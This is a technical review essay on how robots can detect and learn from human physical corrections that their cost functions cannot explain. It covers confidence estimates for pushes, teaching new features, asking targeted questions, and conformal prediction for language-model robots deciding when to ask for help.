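Cutting a robot's power can be dangerous because its arm may sag or drop what it is carrying. ISO 10218-2 has separate clauses on holding position, loss of power and moving a robot without drive power.

A household robot therefore needs a fallback suited to each stage of a task. It could put the cup down on the nearest clear surface, or it might loosen its pull on the sleeve and keep the gripper near the arm. Designers can prepare these fallbacks without knowing what the person will object to, as long as they know what the robot is holding and whom it is supporting.

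Stopping or hesitating can also confuse people. Someone who sees a robot slow down may assume it is letting her pass when it is about to carry on, or she may stop to let it pass while it waits for her. Trautman describes a similar problem between two robots that both move aside in the same direction, correct at the same moment and never get past each other.

The comfort studies provide little evidence on when slowing down helps or when caution fails. In the experiment by Jafari and colleagues, no participant encountered a robot that hesitated or moved slower than walking pace. In the pilot study for the delivery robot, some people were confused when the robot moved aside at ten metres, which hints that caution can come too early. Li notes that some people want a dressing robot to move slowly so that they feel safe, while others prefer it to be quick.

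None of these experiments tested a robot that slowed down because it could not explain what the person wanted. They therefore do not show whether the person would realise that the robot needed help and use the extra time to correct it.

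## What should a robot learn from a correction it cannot explain?

A robot arm carries a cup of coffee to a table, but it has gripped the cup at the wrong angle. A person takes hold of the arm and turns the cup upright. The robot measures only one thing she might care about, the distance to the table. Turning the cup also shifts the robot's hand a little, so the robot infers that she wants the cup at a different height and plans a new path. On the new path the cup is still tilted, so she has to turn it again. In an example that Bobu and colleagues plotted, a robot in this situation kept changing the weight it gave to table distance, and its path began to oscillate.

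The robot in the example used a standard learning rule:

$$\hat\theta' = \hat\theta - \alpha\,(\Phi_D - \Phi_R)$$

Φ_R denotes the features of the robot's planned path, and Φ_D those of the path the person's push seems to indicate. The learning rate α sets the size of each change, and the hat on θ marks an estimate. If the person pushes the arm down, Φ_D is smaller than Φ_R, so the weight on table distance goes up and the robot carries the cup lower from then on. This is useful if she meant to lower the cup. But the rule treats every change in a known feature as deliberate, so the robot also learns from changes she caused by accident while correcting something else.

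*Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) addresses a milder version of this problem, in which the robot's model includes all the relevant features but people disturb some of them unintentionally. The robot updates only the feature that a push changed most. In one simulation, a person wanted her coffee carried closer to the table but tended to pull it towards her body as well. On average, she had to correct the robot at 5.24 time steps when it updated every feature, and at 3.56 when it updated one feature at a time. This method doesn't help when the model lacks the feature she cares about. If the model includes only distance from the table, that will always be the feature that changed most.

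### Was there an easier way to do it?

When the robot learned from demonstrations, it could evaluate every combination of weights and β after the person had finished, but that takes too long while somebody is holding the arm. In 2018, Bobu and colleagues proposed a quicker test for pushes, in which the robot checks whether the person could have produced the same change with less effort. Someone who wants the cup lower will probably push straight down. If she pushes mostly sideways and the cup happens to drop a little, she probably wanted something else.

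The robot first works out what path the push implies:

$$x_D = x_R + \mu A^{-1}\tilde u$$

Here x_R is the planned path, and *ũ* contains the push at the moment it happened and zeros at every other moment. Multiplying by A⁻¹ spreads the push over the neighbouring parts of the path, so that the path bends smoothly instead of jumping at one point. The number μ sets how far it bends. The robot calculates the features of the bent path x_D, and then searches for the weakest push *u*\* that would have given the same feature values. It compares this with the actual push *u*:

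$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\left(\lVert u\rVert^2 - \lVert u^*\rVert^2\right)}$$

The robot measures a push as *k* torques, one for each joint. The sum of their squares, ‖u‖², represents the person's effort, so the bracket contains the effort she wasted. λ sets how much the person is assumed to mind effort compared with the task. A high β̂ means that she changed the known features efficiently.

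Suppose *k* = 7, λ = 1 and ‖u‖² = 10. If the least effort that would have worked is 9.5, she wasted 0.5 and β̂ is 7. If the least effort is 2, she wasted 8 and β̂ is 0.44. In a simplified case where only the downward part of a push affects the distance to the table, the first push is about 13 degrees off vertical and the second is about 63 degrees off.

The formula comes from the Boltzmann model, with the added assumption that the person first decides what feature values she wants and then chooses a push that achieves them. The robot can then compare her push only with others that would have had the same effect on its features. These all have the same task cost, whatever the weights are, so the weights cancel and only effort is left. The probability of her push is then roughly proportional to

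$$\beta^{k/2}\, e^{-\beta\lambda\left(\lVert u\rVert^2 - \lVert u^*\rVert^2\right)}$$

and β̂ is the value of β that makes this expression largest. The first factor grows with β because a higher β concentrates the probability on fewer pushes. The second shrinks with β, and does so faster the more effort she wasted.

People often change several features at once, so the robot calculates a separate β̂ for each feature it knows. If somebody pushes the cup down and it also drifts towards the laptop, β̂ can be high for the table and low for the laptop, and the robot learns mainly about the table.

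Because the weights cancel, β̂ is quick to calculate, but it doesn't show whether the person cares about the feature she changed. If the arm passes in front of her face and she pushes it straight down, β̂ for table distance will be high, and the robot will learn to stay near the table. The demonstrations had the same weakness, since avoiding the laptop happened to coincide with avoiding the person's body.

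The formula also makes β̂ depend on how hard she pushes. In the simplified case, doubling the force without changing the direction quadruples the wasted effort and cuts β̂ to a quarter of its value. The push at 63 degrees would have a β̂ of 7 instead of 0.44 if she used a quarter of the force. A robot could therefore learn from a gentle nudge and dismiss a hard shove in the same direction, which is worrying because people probably shove hardest when they are alarmed.

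### How β̂ changes what the robot learns

The robot still needs to know which values of β̂ count as low. Bobu and colleagues collected pushes whose purpose they knew, and fitted one curve to the β̂ values of the explicable pushes and another to those of the inexplicable ones. When a new push arrives, the robot compares the heights of the two curves at the new β̂. If it starts from even odds, the probability that the push was explicable (E = 1) is

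$$P(E{=}1\mid\hat\beta)=\frac{P(\hat\beta\mid E{=}1)}{P(\hat\beta\mid E{=}1)+P(\hat\beta\mid E{=}0)}$$

Suppose a β̂ of 7 is nine times as common among explicable pushes as among inexplicable ones. The probability that the first push is explicable is then 90 per cent. If a β̂ of 0.44 is four times as common among inexplicable pushes as among explicable ones, the probability that the second push is explicable is 20 per cent.

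The robot uses this probability to scale the standard rule:

$$\hat\theta' = \hat\theta - \alpha\,p\,(\Phi_D - \Phi_R)$$

The factor *p* is the probability that the push was explicable, adjusted for how plausible the feature change is if the push was explicable and if it was not. At *p* = 1 the robot learns as much as under the standard rule, and at *p* = 0 it does not change the weights. If α is 0.1 and a push reduces the summed distance to the table by 4, the standard rule raises the weight by 0.4. Without the plausibility adjustment, the scaled rule raises it by 0.36 for the first push in the example and by 0.08 for the second.

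Small wrong lessons can still add up. Someone whose push didn't work is likely to push again, and if the robot judges each push separately, five pushes at *p* = 0.2 do as much damage as one push under the standard rule. The method works best when inexplicable pushes have a *p* very close to zero, as in the tilted-cup example, where Bobu and colleagues' robot kept a smooth path.

The two curves depend on the robot, its features and the people who push it, so designers have to collect labelled pushes before the robot can use the method. But they cannot collect pushes about a requirement nobody has thought of. Bobu and colleagues worked around this by hiding known features from the robot. A push to straighten the cup, for example, counted as inexplicable when the robot had no feature for the cup's angle. This is a sensible substitute, but pushes about truly unforeseen requirements may have a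 different spread of β̂ values.

Designers must also choose a value for how much an inexplicable push is likely to disturb the known features. If they set it far too high or low, *p* goes to 1 and the robot returns to learning from everything. Bobu and colleagues say they cannot yet automate this calibration. The value of λ matters less because it rescales every β̂ in the same way, and the curves compensate as long as the designers don't change λ afterwards.

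### Did it reduce unintended learning?

The researchers collected labelled pushes by asking 12 people to correct an arm as it carried a cup along a fixed path. Each person pushed only once per run, to change the distance to the table, the distance to a person or the angle of the cup. The robot did not learn during the runs. Afterwards, the researchers calculated what β̂ would have been for robots with different sets of features, so one robot might be able to explain a push that another could not.

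β̂ was significantly higher for explicable pushes (F(1,521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017). For inexplicable pushes it was close to zero, while for explicable ones it was higher on average but varied widely, because some people pushed more skilfully than others. The inexplicable pushes still changed the known features noticeably, so a robot that learned from every push would have learned something false. The number 521 suggests a large sample, but all the pushes came from the same 12 people and the researchers scored them repeatedly. They also don't report how often the robot would have misjudged a single push, which matters more to a user than the difference in averages.

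A second study tested the scaled rule while the robot was learning. Twelve other people each corrected a robot in four tasks. In two, it carried a cup too high above the table, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each problem, the robot had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. Everyone did each task with both the standard and the scaled rule, in random order and without knowing how either worked. They did two recorded rounds each time, for a total of 192 runs.

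The main measure was regret, the difference between the features of the ideal path and those of the path the robot followed. When the robot lacked the relevant feature, regret was significantly lower with the scaled rule (p = 0.001). When the robot had the feature, there was no significant difference (p = 0.9991), so the added caution did not noticeably impair ordinary learning. The researchers also measured the total distance the weights moved during each run, which is greater when they swing back and forth. When the robot could not explain the corrections, the weights moved significantly less under the scaled rule (p = 0.0025).

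Participants reported less unintended learning with the scaled rule (p = 0.0046), on a scale that included statements such as "I had to undo corrections that I gave the robot." Their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the robot completed the task as they wanted (p = 0.348) or whether it understood them (p = 0.46). The published p-value for unintended learning doesn't quite match its test statistic, F(1,7) = 9.15, which would give a p-value of about 0.02. That would be weaker evidence, but still significant by the usual standard.

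The finding that the robot learns fewer wrong things is credible because the regret, the movement of the weights and the participants' answers all support it. But the conditions favoured the method. The robot knew exactly where the objects and the person were, and they stayed in the same places. The calibration pushes had involved the same two features that people corrected in the study, table distance and cup angle. The twelve participants were aged 18 to 30 and came from the campus community, and ten had a technical background. The 2018 and 2020 papers report the same two studies, so the second doesn't replicate the first.

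The researchers also chose what participants should want, showing them the wrong path and then the right one before each task. This gave a clear standard for measuring regret, but it meant that everyone knew what to correct and how the result should look. Someone at home who feels vaguely uneasy about a robot's movements may push less decisively or change her mind halfway. Bobu and colleagues leave changes of mind to future work.

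### Do people push efficiently?

The method depends on people pushing efficiently when they correct a feature the robot knows. But someone may push inefficiently because she is reaching from a wheelchair, has little strength in one arm or wants to avoid touching a hot cup. Her β̂ would be low even if she only wanted the cup nearer the table, and the robot would disregard a correction it could have understood.

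*Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a related assumption, that people trade effort against precision. Sixty people supervised an arm that put coloured shapes into matching holes. They believed they were teaching the robot, but it followed a script. If left alone, it would succeed in 75 per cent of its attempts for some participants and 25 per cent for others.

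Across nearly 2,000 corrections, people who used more effort tended to place the shape more precisely, but the correlation was weak. When the robot was unreliable, the correlation was weaker if it exaggerated its movements to show where it was going than if it took the most direct route. Wang and colleagues read the correlation as support for the usual models of corrections. It supports β̂ only indirectly, because it shows that extra effort improved precision somewhat but doesn't show that people found the easiest push for the change they wanted.

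The study also shows that a robot cannot assume it is doing well when nobody pushes it. People failed to correct about 11 per cent of the unreliable robot's impending mistakes, compared with 3 per cent of the reliable robot's. Wang and colleagues suggest that people give a poor robot the benefit of the doubt until it is clearly about to fail. If so, a person whose household robot keeps disregarding her pushes might come to see it as unreliable and correct it less often. The robot would then receive fewer pushes it could not explain, even though it still was not meeting her requirement.

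### What the push leaves out

β̂ uses the force and direction of a push, but when the person pushes can also be informative. If she lets the robot carry an upright cup at any height and takes hold of the arm only when the cup tilts, the timing suggests that height is not the problem.

Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, trained a model to predict when people would intervene, and used the timing of corrections to help infer where they wanted the robot to go. This improved the robot's guesses when a correction had only just begun, but added little to its estimate of the precise goal once the person had finished and let go. Timing also reflects what people expect of the robot. In the 2025 study, participants corrected the reliable robot earlier than the unreliable one, except when its movements disguised where it was going.

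In Wang and Fitzgerald's (2026) *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, the robot draws a more modest conclusion from each correction. It assumes only that the person prefers the corrected movement to the one it replaced, not that the corrected movement is ideal. It also learns from the seconds before the intervention, assuming that the person thought its behaviour was getting worse. The study used 876 corrections by 120 people. Comparing the corrected movement with the one it replaced was particularly good for inferring the goal, and the behaviour before the intervention was good for predicting when people would step in. Combining the two did well at both, even for people whose corrections were not in the training data.

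Treating a push as a comparison gives the robot less to get wrong, but the robot still lacks the missing feature. If it measures only height, it will still conclude that she prefers the new height. Predicting interventions might be more useful, because a robot that expects somebody to grab the arm at a certain point could slow down or ask beforehand, even if it didn't know why. Wang and Fitzgerald did not test the method on corrections that the robot's features could not explain, and its predictions would also be less accurate if the robot could not measure the cause.

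People can also correct a robot by changing its surroundings instead of its movement. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, point out that dragging a robot's arm away from a laptop also moves it away from the edge of the table, lengthens its path and changes its posture. The robot may take any of these changes as the reason for the correction. They propose replaying the robot's movement unchanged while the person rearranges the objects until the movement is acceptable. If she moves only the laptop, the correction must be about the laptop.

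The researchers tested this with a laptop beside a cup that the robot did not need to avoid. When they moved the robot, none of their methods learned that only the laptop mattered. When they moved the laptop, a method that described each object by its type and its position relative to the robot's hand learned something close to the right rule. That method must be told which objects are present and given a list of properties that might matter, so it can distinguish the laptop from the cup but cannot discover a property missing from the list. The researchers produced all the examples themselves and have not yet run a user study.

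Some newer robots may not use pushes at all. *TATIC* (2026) points out that current vision-language-action models, which control a robot from images and written instructions, do not explicitly model force. Unless designers add force modelling, such a robot has no measured push from which to calculate β̂.

### What happens to the person's request?

The scaled rule prevents the robot from learning the wrong lesson, but the robot still tilts the cup. In the user study, a robot without a feature for the cup's angle could not learn to hold it upright under either rule. This may be why participants noticed less unintended learning but did not feel better understood.

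Ignoring a push also makes more work for the person. Losey and colleagues compared a robot that learned from pushes with one that gave way while the person pushed and then returned to its original path. Ten people corrected both robots in three tasks, one of which was to keep a cup upright. They spent significantly less effort and time correcting the robot that learned. That robot had the relevant feature in every task, so the study doesn't show that a robot should learn from pushes it cannot explain. But when a robot with the scaled rule sets *p* close to zero, it behaves much like the robot that returned to its path, and the person has to keep holding the cup upright or push repeatedly.

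Ignoring a correction can be dangerous as well as tiresome. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working close to a person might dismiss a correction it cannot explain and carry on with its task. If the person pushed the arm away because it was about to hit her face, it would come back as soon as she let go. Even if a push is poor evidence about the robot's cost function, the robot can still treat it as a good reason to move away or stop. Losey and colleagues list several such responses from earlier work, including stopping, moving in the direction of the push and making the arm easier to move.

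The robot could also keep the change she made without trying to explain it. In simulations, Losey and colleagues tested a robot that bent the rest of its path in the direction of each push but never changed its weights. It needed more corrections than a robot that learned, because each push affected only part of the path. But a robot can bend its path even if it has no feature for the person's reason. If she turned the cup upright, the robot could hold it at the new angle for at least the next part of the journey, while setting *p* near zero and leaving its weights unchanged.

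Bobu and colleagues did not test keeping a changed path without learning from the push that caused it. When their robot decided not to learn from a push, it went back to the path it had planned. Keeping the change would sometimes be a mistake, such as when somebody had bumped the arm by accident and the new path took the coffee over the laptop. The robot would have to check the new path against the requirements it already knew, and it could drop the change at the end of the run unless the person confirmed it. It would then repeat its original error the next time it carried a cup, unless it asked the person what she had corrected or learned a new feature from her answer.

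## How can the robot find out which requirement it is missing?

The robot cannot tell from a low β which requirement it is missing, so it needs more information from the person. She may have to teach it a new feature, or only show it how much a feature it already knows matters to her.

### Teaching a new feature

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, by Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020), the robot asks the person to teach it only the missing feature. When β falls below the alarm threshold, it requests "feature traces". To give one, the person places the arm where the feature is strong, for instance with the cup directly above the laptop, and guides it away until she is comfortable with the distance. She then repeats this in other directions and from other heights. The robot could instead ask for more demonstrations of the whole task and use a neural network to find what they have in common,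 but Bobu and colleagues argue that a network trained this way may fail in situations far from the demonstrations.

A trace gives the robot an order instead of exact values, because each position should score at least as high as the ones after it. The robot trains a network φ to score any state *s* of the arm and its surroundings between 0 and 1, using the same exponential form as the Boltzmann model:

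$$P(s \text{ ranks above } s') = \frac{e^{\phi(s)}}{e^{\phi(s)} + e^{\phi(s')}}$$

Training adjusts the network until earlier states on a trace tend to rank above later ones. It also pushes the starts of all the traces towards the same score, and does the same for their ends. Every pair of states on a trace is a training example, so a few traces provide a lot of data. Ten traces of 39 states each, the average length in the study, yield 7,410 ordered pairs and another 90 pairs for matching the starts and ends.

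The robot adds the finished feature to its cost function with a weight of zero. It then uses the earlier push that it could not explain to update the weight.

A learned feature can represent preferences that a simple distance cannot. The laptop feature in the study fades out at 30 centimetres, so the robot gains nothing by moving further away than that. Someone who wants the cup about 30 centimetres above the table could, in principle, teach this with some traces that start too low and others that start too high, all ending at the right height.

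An expert user taught a real arm six features in this way. The researchers checked the networks at 10,000 arm positions, many of them far from the traces, and found much smaller errors than an untrained network would make. The most complex feature, which discouraged passing between two objects, was learned only roughly. In three further tasks, the robot had to combine one learned feature with others it already knew. Its reward function was closer to the true one than that of a network trained on whole demonstrations, even though that network had more data.

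Twelve people without this expertise then taught three features to a simulated arm, using a cursor to move it. Their features were not significantly worse than the expert's (p = 0.096), although a study this small could easily miss a real difference. Reward functions built on their features still performed better than the network trained on an expert's demonstrations. However, an expert supplied the corrections that set the weights, and all twelve participants had a technical background.

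The researchers also told the participants which feature to teach, so the study doesn't show whether somebody who dislikes what the robot did could work out the reason and turn it into traces. Bobu and colleagues warn that people may not know how to teach something as abstract as comfort. When the researchers trained the network on positions and orientations together, it picked up accidental correlations, so they gave it only one or the other. A robot that does not know which feature it is missing would not know which of these inputs to use.

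Giving a trace can also be risky, because it may start with the situation the person wants to prevent, such as a full cup over a laptop. Ngui and colleagues avoid this risk by recording traces with a virtual robot.

*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the method to robots that learn from demonstrations before they start work. The person first teaches each feature separately, then demonstrates how to combine them. She has to think of the features herself, because there is no failed correction to remind her of one.

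### Conditions and words

Many requirements apply only under certain conditions. Someone may want an open cup kept away from her laptop but not mind where the robot carries a closed one. Ngui and colleagues recorded traces with an open cup and an equal number of "no preference" traces with a closed cup. The feature should stay constant along the closed-cup traces. The 2020 network has no input for whether a cup is open, so it learned the same feature for both. Two networks with this input had almost no error for the closed cup.

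In *Context Matters*, Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) propose that the robot learn such conditions by asking about one feature at a time. The robot shows the person two scenes and asks, for example, in which one it keeps a better distance from the laptop. The person might choose a scene with an empty mug over one with a full mug close to the laptop. If the question is about distance to a stove that is switched off, the person can answer that both scenes are equally good. In simulation, this method needed a tenth as many questions as methods that learned the conditions indirectly. Twelve people also taught the robot their own conditions, which differed from person to person. But the robot must already have the basic feature and be able to sense the condition, such as how full the mug is.

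The person could also tell the robot what is wrong. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, a system that accepts typed corrections such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" A language model decides whether the robot's features already cover the complaint. If they don't, the model names a new feature and writes the code to compute it. It can also broaden a feature, such as from laptops to electronics in general, and remove features that seem irrelevant. The robot then learns the features' weights from demonstrations.

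In a simulated task that required all three kinds of edit, FLEX scored 0.99 on a scale from 0 (the worst path) to 1 (the best). An earlier method that could only add features scored 0.69. Asking the same language model to rewrite the whole feature list in one step gave a score of 0.78, so the separate steps helped.

Twelve people then typed corrections for a simulated arm. They rated FLEX significantly higher at performing the task, understanding their intent and avoiding unintended consequences than the method that only added features. But the researchers had decided beforehand which path was correct, and participants saw it next to the robot's path. FLEX also relies on the language model's common sense, and according to the paper, it breaks down for personal or counterintuitive preferences. This is a serious limitation because designers are least likely to have foreseen those preferences.

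Words and traces suit different requirements. A person can easily say that she wants fragile things handled gently but might struggle to show it in a few arm movements. Exactly how close is too close may be easier to show than to say. FLEX ignores information about degree when it comes in words, so typing "stay *even further* away from the laptop" does not increase the weight on laptop distance.

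### Finding a neglected feature

When the robot already has the right feature, it can use the demonstrations to look for the missing requirement. Merker and colleagues' method in *Robots That Know What to Ask* relies on people keeping the features they attend to fairly constant. When a person concentrates on the cup and forgets the laptop, the cup's tilt barely changes between demonstrations, but its distance from the laptop might be 20 centimetres in one and 60 in the next.

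How much variation counts as a lot depends on the feature and the task. The robot therefore simulates demonstrations for every combination of features a person might attend to. It records how much each feature varies when the simulated demonstrator attends to it and when she doesn't, then compares the real demonstrations with both sets of results.

In a made-up example, the robot knows two features, height and laptop distance. The observed variation in height has a likelihood of 0.4 if the person attended to height and 0.05 if she neglected it. For laptop distance, the likelihoods are 0.02 and 0.3. If all four combinations were equally probable beforehand, the robot's conclusions are:

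| What she neglected | Combined likelihood | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop distance only | 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 | 83% |
| Both | 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015 | 10% |
| Neither | 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.008 | 6% |
| Height only | 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001 | 1% |

The robot picks the most probable row, says that it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop, and asks for new demonstrations that focus on it.

Low variation can mislead the robot, though. If the laptop never moves and a person always takes the same route past it, her distance from it stays constant, and the robot will assume that she paid attention to that distance even if she never thought about it.

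A missing feature can cause the opposite error. Someone who keeps the cup away from her body may let its height and its distance from the laptop vary. If the robot has no feature for her body, it will ask about the height or the laptop, neither of which she cares about. Checking β first would make sense. If a known hypothesis such as "keep the cup upright" explains her behaviour well and only the laptop distance varies, the robot can reasonably ask about the laptop. If no hypothesis explains her behaviour, the robot probably needs a new feature or a better model of how she moves. Merker and colleagues did not test this case, because every requirement in their experiments was on the robot's list.

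### Why each feature needs its own β

A robot with a single β cannot tell indifference from inattention, which is why Merker and colleagues give each feature its own:

$$P(\text{path} \mid \theta, \beta) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\,\theta_i\,\Phi_i(\text{path})\Big)$$

This example uses rewards, so higher values are better. Suppose the demonstrations fit a product βθ, where θ is a feature's weight, of 4 for keeping the cup upright and 0 for keeping away from the laptop. If the robot uses a single β of 4, the weights must be 1 and 0, and it concludes that keeping away from the laptop doesn't matter. If each feature has its own β, the β for the laptop feature might be 0, in which case that feature's θ could be anything.

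Because the robot keeps separate values for the weight and β, it can use new demonstrations to tell the two explanations apart. It has asked the person to focus on the laptop, so it now assumes that β for this feature is 4. If the new demonstrations fit a product of 4, the weight is 1, and she cares about the laptop but had neglected it. If they fit a product of 0 again, the weight is 0, and she is indifferent to the laptop.

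When the robot combines the two sets of demonstrations, it assumes a low β for the laptop in the old set and for every other feature in the new set. So if the person lets the cup tilt a little while concentrating on the laptop, the robot doesn't learn that tilting is acceptable.

### Did naming the feature help?

Merker and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a real robot arm carrying a mug. Before the demonstrations, the robot either gave no guidance, moved the mug along the path it currently rated best, or named the feature it was uncertain about. Each person tried all three conditions and, in each one, gave three demonstrations for each of two tasks. The researchers added these demonstrations to a fixed initial set and measured how much the quality of the learned behaviour changed, as a share of the range from the worst path to the best.

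| What the robot did first | Average change |
|---|---|
| Named the uncertain feature | +0.021 |
| Gave no guidance | −0.018 |
| Showed its current behaviour | −0.016 |

The differences were statistically significant (F(2,22) = 14.94, p < 0.001), but the improvement was small, at about 2 per cent of the range. Without an explanation, the robot did slightly worse after three more demonstrations than before.

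The improvement depended on the separate β values. When the researchers treated all the demonstrations alike, the condition with an explanation scored −0.017, about the same as no guidance. When they used the separate values in all three conditions, the remaining differences were not significant. In practice, a robot could not use the separate values in every condition, because it would not know what a person had focused on unless it had told her what to focus on. The explanation therefore helped mainly by letting the robot interpret the demonstrations correctly, and there is less evidence that it improved the demonstrations themselves.

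Naming the feature changed what people did. Most said they had emphasised the feature the robot named, whereas people who had watched the robot move often misidentified the problem. But participants interpreted "distance to the laptop" differently. Some showed the robot a safe working distance, while others moved the mug as far from the laptop as they could. Naming the feature did not significantly reduce the effort people reported. Five participants preferred being told the feature, five preferred watching the robot first and two preferred no guidance.

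The explanation always named the right feature, so the study did not test whether the robot could find it. The participants were also told to care about all four requirements, so nobody was indifferent to any of them. Merker and colleagues tested detection only in simulation, with demonstrators who followed the same model of attention the robot used to interpret them. Real people's attention may wander during a single demonstration, which the model does not allow for.

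### Choosing between two motions

Asking for another demonstration makes more work for someone who has already struggled to show what she wants. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, by Merker and colleagues, the robot instead generates two motions and asks which one she prefers. Before asking, it keeps what it has learned about the features she attended to and discards its estimates for the ones she neglected. It also assumes that features a language model labels irrelevant have weights close to zero. Most of the robot's remaining uncertainty is then about the neglected features, and it chooses the pair of motions that should reduce this uncertainty the most when she compares them.

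Suppose the robot starts with even odds that she cares about its distance from people. If it expects her to choose motion A with 90 per cent probability whether or not she cares, it will learn nothing from her answer. If it instead expects her to choose A with 90 per cent probability if she cares and B with 90 per cent probability if she doesn't, a single answer will move the odds to nine to one.

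After five questions in simulation, this method did 13 per cent better than a standard one that kept the misleading estimates, and after ten it did 11 per cent better. In a study with 12 people, discarding those estimates and naming the uncertain feature each improved what the robot learned, and doing both worked best. Naming the feature also made the questions easier to answer, and participants reported a lower workload.

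People who answered questions rated the physical demand at 3.8 on average, compared with 31.7 for those who had guided the real arm in the earlier study. Overall workload was also lower, but not significantly. The two groups were different people, and the group answering questions watched a simulated robot.

In simulations with a single neglected feature, naming it helped at first, but the robot's performance declined as it asked more questions. Answers about the laptop alone do not show how to balance it against keeping the cup low. One participant was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others, while another liked being the one to balance them. The researchers again told the robot which features were neglected. If it had mistaken a feature the person was attending to for a neglected one, it would have discarded something the person had taught it correctly.

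### Asking or inferring?

Questions interrupt people, so the robot should ask only if the answer is worth more than what it could infer. *Inference VS. Explicitness. Do We Really Need the Perfect Predictor?*, by Domínguez-Vidal and Sanfeliu, compares inferring what people want with letting them state it. Eighteen volunteers each carried an aluminium bar together with a robot through an area with at least eight routes to the goal. In one run, the robot predicted how the person would push over the next second and inferred the route from that. In another, the person could press buttons on the handle for left, right or straight on. A baseline run had neither the prediction nor the buttons.

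Volunteers trusted the robot more with either system than in the baseline run, and rated both systems higher for comfort and the robot's contribution to fluency. They pushed with an average force of 5.15 newtons when using the buttons and 8.00 newtons when the robot used predictions. The paper reports a significant effect on force (p = 0.035), but its test statistic gives a p-value just above 0.05 for three conditions and 18 people, so this evidence is weak. When asked to choose, volunteers considered the buttons safer and easier and the predictions more natural and fluid, but had no clear favourite for the task as a whole.

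The predictor was more than 92 per cent accurate, but three buttons did about as well. A simple way for people to state what they want can therefore replace a lot of inference. But people can't use buttons to state a requirement that the designers didn't foresee. The volunteers also decided when to press a button, so the study does not show how they would react to a robot that stopped to ask. One said they would like the robot to do the task without having to tell it anything. Another felt more relieved having a way to take control when necessary.

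The studies of questions and demonstrations also don't establish how much of a problem interruptions would be, because their participants had come to teach a robot. Someone cooking dinner might answer the first question patiently but be annoyed by the tenth and dismiss it without thinking, which would give the robot bad information.

The main reason to ask is that a cautious robot loses time on every trip until it has an answer. If going around the laptop takes an extra five seconds, the detours add almost 17 minutes over 200 trips, whereas answering a question might take ten seconds. If nothing is about to go wrong, the robot can wait to ask until it has put the cup down. Asking makes less sense for a task it will do only once, unless a mistake would be serious.

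However, the person may not know the answer. Merker and colleagues suggest that the robot first ask whether the uncertain feature matters at all, which could spare someone who doesn't care about it from giving more demonstrations. But someone who has never thought about the laptop might say no and regret it if coffee spills on it. Letting that person choose between two motions could help, because they can see what each answer would mean and may recognise a preference they could not have described.

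Asking the person to choose between two motions works only if they differ in what she cares about. A robot with no feature for the cup's angle might offer her a high path and a low path and tilt the cup on both. Whichever she chose, the robot would learn something about height but not tilt. It would do better to ask an open question, such as what it should have done differently, but it would then need a way to turn her answer into a new feature.

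## Can robots that run on language models tell when they have misread a person?

If a robot plans with a language model, a person can tell it in her own words what it should have done differently, and the robot can use her answer without first building a feature. Noticing that it needs to ask is harder. In the earlier experiments, the robot had a list of cost functions, and a low β for all of them was a sign that none fitted. There is no explicit list in a language model that chooses a robot's next step, or in a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction directly into movement. Researchers therefore look for other signs of a misunderstanding, such as how the model divides its confidence between possible actions or how much a situation differs from its training data.

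### Using past cases to decide when to ask

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) proposed a system called KnowNo in *Robots That Ask For Help*. Suppose somebody tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter, one metal and one plastic. A language model writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the system adds E, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, and the system uses the probability it gives each letter as that option's score.

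These scores can be far too confident. KnowNo corrects for this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a threshold from past cases whose right answers are known. For each past case it calculates

$$\kappa_i = 1 - f(x_i, y_i)$$

where *x* is the situation, *y* is the right action and *f* is the model's score for that action. A large κ means that the model gave the right action a low score. With *N* past cases and a tolerated error rate ε, the system sorts the κ values from smallest to largest and takes the one in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. This value is called q̂. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option that scores at least 1 − q̂:

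$$C(x) = \{\,y : f(x,y) \ge 1-\hat q\,\}$$

If one option is left, the robot carries it out. If several are left, it asks the person to choose.

For example, take 19 past cases and a target of 85 per cent. The position is 20 × 0.85 = 17, and the 17th smallest κ belongs to the case with the third-lowest score for the right action. If the three lowest scores were 0.04, 0.09 and 0.15, the threshold is 0.15. Somebody now tells the robot to put her cup on the table:

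| Option | Score | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| A: beside the laptop | 0.48 | Yes |
| B: at the far end | 0.27 | Yes |
| C: on the coaster | 0.14 | No |
| D: on the pile of papers | 0.06 | No |
| E: an option not listed here | 0.05 | No |

The robot asks whether she wants the cup beside the laptop or at the far end. If she had mentioned the coaster and C had scored 0.92, the robot would have acted without asking.

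If the new case comes from the same source as the 19 old ones, the score of its right action is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. Only the lowest three places fall below the threshold, so the robot keeps the right action at least 85 per cent of the time. This guarantee holds however poor the model's scores are, because a worse model leads to a lower threshold and the robot asks more questions. With GPT-3.5, which favoured the letters D and E over A and B, KnowNo still met its target but needed help in 86 per cent of cases, compared with 67 per cent with PaLM-2L, the main model Ren and colleagues used.

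### When the right action is not on the list

If the person wants the robot to hand her the cup, which none of the four suggestions covers, the right answer is E. If E passes the threshold along with other options, the robot asks, and she can tell it what to do. If only A and B pass, as in the table, the robot asks the wrong question, but she can still stop it. If only A passes, the robot puts the cup beside the laptop without asking.

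Option E can be assigned the probability when no other option fits, as a low β could for the earlier robots. But the language model also scores option E, so that score is useful only if the model detects that the other options don't fit. GPT-3.5's bias toward the last letters shows that E can also score highly for an irrelevant reason.

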